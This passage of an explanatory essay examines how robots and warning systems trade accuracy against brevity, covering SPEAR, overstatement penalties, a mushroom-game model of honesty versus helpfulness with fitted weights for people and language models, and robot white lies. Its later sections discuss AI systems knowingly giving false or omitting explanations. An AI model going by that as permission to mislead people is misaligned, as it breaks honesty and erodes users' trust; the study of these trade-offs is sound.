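
- **Action:** the reward for the walk, including any fire the person enters.
- **Time:** the seconds from the start of the message to the person's first step, and to the exit.
- **Answers:** the area the person marks on a map as burning, and whether they can name another safe exit.

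Participants should mark the map after the walk, because marking it first would make them think about the layout before they had to use it. They should rate effort and preference last. Half of them could also do a second task while listening, such as counting alarms, since the case for short explanations is strongest for people who are busy.

The experiment would need many more people than most of those above. If people get out safely as often as they understand the phrase, the four-word warning would succeed 80% of the time and the six-word warning 92%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 127 people per group, or roughly 500 for all four warnings. Distinguishing 92% from 95% would take more than 1,000 per group, so the experiment would probably show only whether the 13-word warning slows people down.

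Testing each person on several warnings would reduce the number of people needed, but someone who has heard that the hallway is past reception will remember it. Each warning a person hears would therefore need a different building, and the experimenter would have to balance which building goes with which warning.

The results would help set the penalty. If people who heard "please note" got out as quickly and as often as those who didn't, a few extra words would do almost no harm, and a high penalty would only deprive people of useful ones. If they were slower by more than the time it takes to say two words, the added length would be hindering them in some other way too. The same design could then compare a relaxed description with an exact one of equal length, to find out which of the two differences Tabrez and colleagues' researchers had liked.

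## When a short but inaccurate description is acceptable

The warning about the central hallway gets the visitor out of the office but leaves them believing that six safe states are on fire. SPEAR counts that as a success, while Hayes and Shah's method would reject the phrase. Whether a program should use the warning depends on how much harm those six false beliefs would do.

### After the escape

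Often the available predicates cannot describe exactly the right states. In an example from Tabrez and colleagues, two fires burn in a central hallway, and no combination of predicates picks out only those two states. An exact method therefore finds no description. SPEAR names the whole hallway, which is inaccurate but lets the visitor escape, so its description is more useful here than none.

But a false belief can do harm later, or on a walk the program didn't account for. A visitor who returns the next day may still take the longer route. If someone calls for help from the safe end of the hallway, the visitor may assume that nobody can reach that person. A visitor who looks through the hallway door and sees no smoke may ignore the next warning.

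The same can happen between robots. Movo warns Sawyer of a bad reward "when energy drink is in the trash", and this warning applies to every energy drink on the table. If one of the cans were empty, Sawyer would leave it there, and might keep leaving empty cans until something corrected its reward function.

Vagueness is a bigger problem in a request than in a warning. Hayes and Shah cite a finding by Stefanie Tellex and colleagues that precise requests for help worked better than vague ones. A robot that needs a particular table leg gains little from saying "hand me a part", because most parts are the wrong one. A warning can be less precise because people can usually avoid more than they need to safely.

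### A charge for each safe state

SPEAR's objective penalizes words and any overlap with the desired route, but not overlap with safe states elsewhere. The hallway phrase would receive the same penalty if it covered sixty safe states instead of six. A stricter threshold for success wouldn't change this, because false beliefs about places off the route don't affect the reward from the visitor's walk.

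A designer could add a charge w for each safe state that a phrase wrongly describes. If $m_j$ is the number of safe states off the route that phrase j covers, the objective becomes

$$\sum_j (c_j + L\,n_j + w\,m_j)\,x_j$$

In the office example, the two room phrases cover no safe states, so together they still cost 8. The hallway phrase costs 4 + 6w. The two options are equal when

$$4 + 6w = 8, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

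If w is below two-thirds of a word, the program names the hallway. Above that, it names the two rooms.

The program should use the true reward function to count safe states, because its list contains only the fires it predicts the visitor will meet. A phrase that also covers an unlisted fire describes that fire correctly and shouldn't incur the penalty.

The formula also penalizes a safe state twice when two chosen phrases cover it, although the listener forms only one false belief. To prevent this, a designer can replace the last term with $w\sum_i y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if any chosen phrase covers safe state i. This adds a variable for every safe state, which could slow the program in a large building. It also lets the designer set a different penalty for each state, such as a higher one for a room where people may be waiting for help.

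A similar penalty could apply to understatement. Leaving out a fire loses the visitor 100 points multiplied by the chance that they walk into it. At the 0.8 points per word derived earlier from speaking time, a four-word phrase loses 3.2 points, so a fire is worth mentioning if that chance is above 3.2%. SPEAR mentions a fire only if a simulated walk runs into it. If the chance is 3.2%, SPEAR would miss the fire about 72% of the time with ten simulated walks.

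### Who is listening, and how often

The same rate of 0.8 points per word can help set w. The hallway phrase is four words shorter, which is worth 3.2 points, so it is the better choice only if the six false beliefs lead to an average loss of less than 3.2 points. The table uses invented listeners and a loss of 100 points when someone goes without help.

| Listener | Average loss from the six false beliefs | w, in words | Cost of the hallway phrase | Cheapest |
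|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor who leaves and never returns | 0 points | 0 | 4 | hallway |
| Visitor with a 1% chance of leaving someone without help | 1 point | 0.2 | 5.3 | hallway |
| Fire warden with a 10% chance of doing so | 10 points | 2.1 | 16.5 | rooms |
| Employee who later makes four trips, each five steps longer | 20 points | 4.2 | 29 | rooms |

A short but inaccurate description suits someone who will follow it once and has no other business in the building. For an employee, the harm from the mistaken belief adds up with every trip until somebody corrects it.

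A penalty per state doesn't measure lost trust well, because discovering one false alarm may do as much damage as discovering six. Suppose the discovery raises the chance that someone ignores the next warning from 5% to 15%, and ignoring it carries a penalty of 100 points. The discovery then adds an average penalty of 10 points, provided there is a next warning. That penalty would outweigh the benefit of the four saved words if the chance of both a discovery and another warning were above 32%. A chance that high is unlikely for a visitor to an office, but quite possible for someone who works beside a talking robot every day.

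Tabrez and colleagues don't mention harm from overstatement among SPEAR's limitations. Each description in their studies concerned a single task, so nobody had to rely on its false part afterwards. The preference for relaxed descriptions in those studies is therefore not evidence about fire wardens or employees.

### Telling the listener how far to rely on the words

Hayes and Shah measure a description's overstatement and understatement as error rates. The robot can use these rates to tell the listener how far to rely on the description, so it can give an inexact description without leaving the errors unmarked.

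The rates need careful wording because they depend on the denominator. Suppose the office has 100 states and three fires, two in the hallway and one in the west wing. "In the central hallway" wrongly covers six of the 97 safe states, an overstatement rate of 6%, and misses one of the three fires, an understatement rate of 33%. But six of the eight hallway states are safe, so the phrase is wrong about 75% of the states it describes. Someone deciding whether to enter the hallway to help a colleague needs to know that 75% figure, while someone choosing another corridor may care more that only one of the 92 states outside the hallway has a fire.

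Few people could use percentages during a fire, but a program could convert them into a word or two. "In part of the central hallway" is six words long, two fewer than the pair of room phrases, and doesn't imply that the whole hallway is burning. The visitor should therefore lose less trust in the description if they see a clear stretch. It doesn't identify the safe part, so they will probably still avoid the whole hallway. Room names would be more useful to the fire warden.

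Some listeners may not need the hedge. "There's a fire in the central hallway" is literally true if any part of the hallway is burning, but SPEAR's model of the listener adds a penalty to all eight states. Suppose a visitor takes the sentence to mean that one of the eight is burning, and their usual route crosses four of them. They face a 50% chance of losing 100 points, which is enough to justify a detour of a few steps. This true belief would lead to the same behaviour as the false belief that all eight are burning. "The north half of the building is on fire" is harder to defend this way, since most people would take it to mean the whole area.

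### How people trade truth against usefulness

People often give inaccurate answers because these are easier to use. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, mention research showing that people often round to the nearest five minutes when telling the time, but give the exact time to someone who is setting a watch.

*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off with a game in which true statements can be useless and false ones useful. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) had introduced the game as an alternative to older signalling games. In those older games, only one action earns a reward, and knowing the state of the world is the same as knowing what to do.

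The participant plays a guide in a forest of edible mushrooms. Each mushroom is worth the sum of the scores for its colour and its pattern. In one version, green scores +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots score +1, a solid colour 0 and stripes −1. A tourist who doesn't know the scores picks one mushroom from a patch of three. The guide helps by telling the tourist the score of one feature, and can give a false score.

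The model behind the study gives each statement a value:

$$U = \lambda \times \text{helpfulness} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{honesty}$$

Honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Helpfulness is the average true value of the mushroom the tourist picks after hearing the statement. The weight λ is 0 for a guide who cares only about truth and 1 for one who cares only about the tourist's choice.

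Suppose a patch has a spotted red mushroom worth +1, a solid red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3. Assume the tourist treats unknown scores as zero and picks each mushroom with probability proportional to e raised to its estimated value.

| What the guide says | True? | Average value of the tourist's pick |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | −0.67 |
| "Red is 0" | yes | −0.67 |
| "Spots are +1" | yes | −0.06 |
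| "Blue is −2" | yes | 0.28 |
| "Spots are +2" | no | 0.47 |

The exaggeration about spots helps the tourist most, but the true statement "Blue is −2" helps nearly as much, so a guide would prefer the exaggeration only if λ were above 0.91. If the only alternative were silence, and silence scored zero for honesty, the guide would exaggerate at any λ above 0.47.

Sumers and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, participants chose freely among 30 statements and aimed for both truth and usefulness. In the second, participants used a slider to choose between making a given statement and staying silent when truth and usefulness conflicted. They were more willing to make a false statement the more it helped the tourist.

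Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, documentation for a computer implementation of the model, lists the fitted weights. For participants given no special instructions, λ was 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. For those steered towards truth it was 0.35 and 0.15, and for those steered towards usefulness, 0.85 and 0.90. Both weights without instructions lie between 0.47 and 0.91, so in the patch above, a guide with either weight would rather exaggerate than say nothing, but would rather say "Blue is −2" than exaggerate.

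A warning system could copy this pattern by naming the hallway when it has no accurate phrase and the two rooms when it has one. The evidence for doing so is limited, because the worst outcome in the game is a mushroom that tastes bad. The honesty score also treats a small exaggeration the same as a complete fabrication. The model covers only the current patch, as SPEAR covers only the current walk. A tourist who still believes that spots are +2, and later learns that blue is −2, will value a spotted blue mushroom at 0 when it is really worth −1.

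If a language model writes the warning, the designer's prompt can change this weight. Liu and colleagues gave the mushroom task to several language models. Asking them to reason before answering raised λ from 0.68 to 0.90 for the chat version of LLaMA 2 but hardly changed it for GPT-4 (0.35 to 0.32). Both models are long out of date, but a designer could run the same test on a current one.

### White lies from a robot

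Chakraborti and colleagues point out that if a robot's corrections didn't have to agree with its own model, it could give explanations it knows are untrue. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, adds that such explanations might be shorter or easier than true ones and explores the idea in a study of people's opinions.

One of the study's cases takes place after an earthquake. The participant is following a winding route through a building, and a teammate with the original map asks why. The map shows a direct path through a door on the left, but rubble now blocks it. Mentioning only one pile of rubble doesn't justify the detour, so an honest explanation has to mention every pile. A single false statement, such as "the door is locked," might satisfy the teammate in fewer words. The study asked participants what they thought of explanations in this situation.

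Such opinions can show whether people find a white lie acceptable in principle. To learn what harm the lie does, researchers would have to let people discover it and then see whether they follow the next instruction. The teammate might also act on the lie by looking for a key, or by avoiding the door after someone has cleared the rubble.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning and explanation, uses "lie" for information that the agent knows is false. By that definition, a program that knows where the fires are is lying when it says the north half of the building is on fire. The book also suggests that a minimal explanation could be a lie by omission, since it may stay short by relying on the person's false beliefs. For example, an explanation might leave out a fire because the visitor doesn't know about the exit beside it.

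A building's managers could avoid some of this deception by agreeing in advance on what the phrases mean. If staff learn that a warning names the whole zone containing a fire, "central hallway" no longer misleads them about its eight states. They would still keep out of the six safe states, so a fire warden would need more detail. A first-time visitor also wouldn't know the convention.
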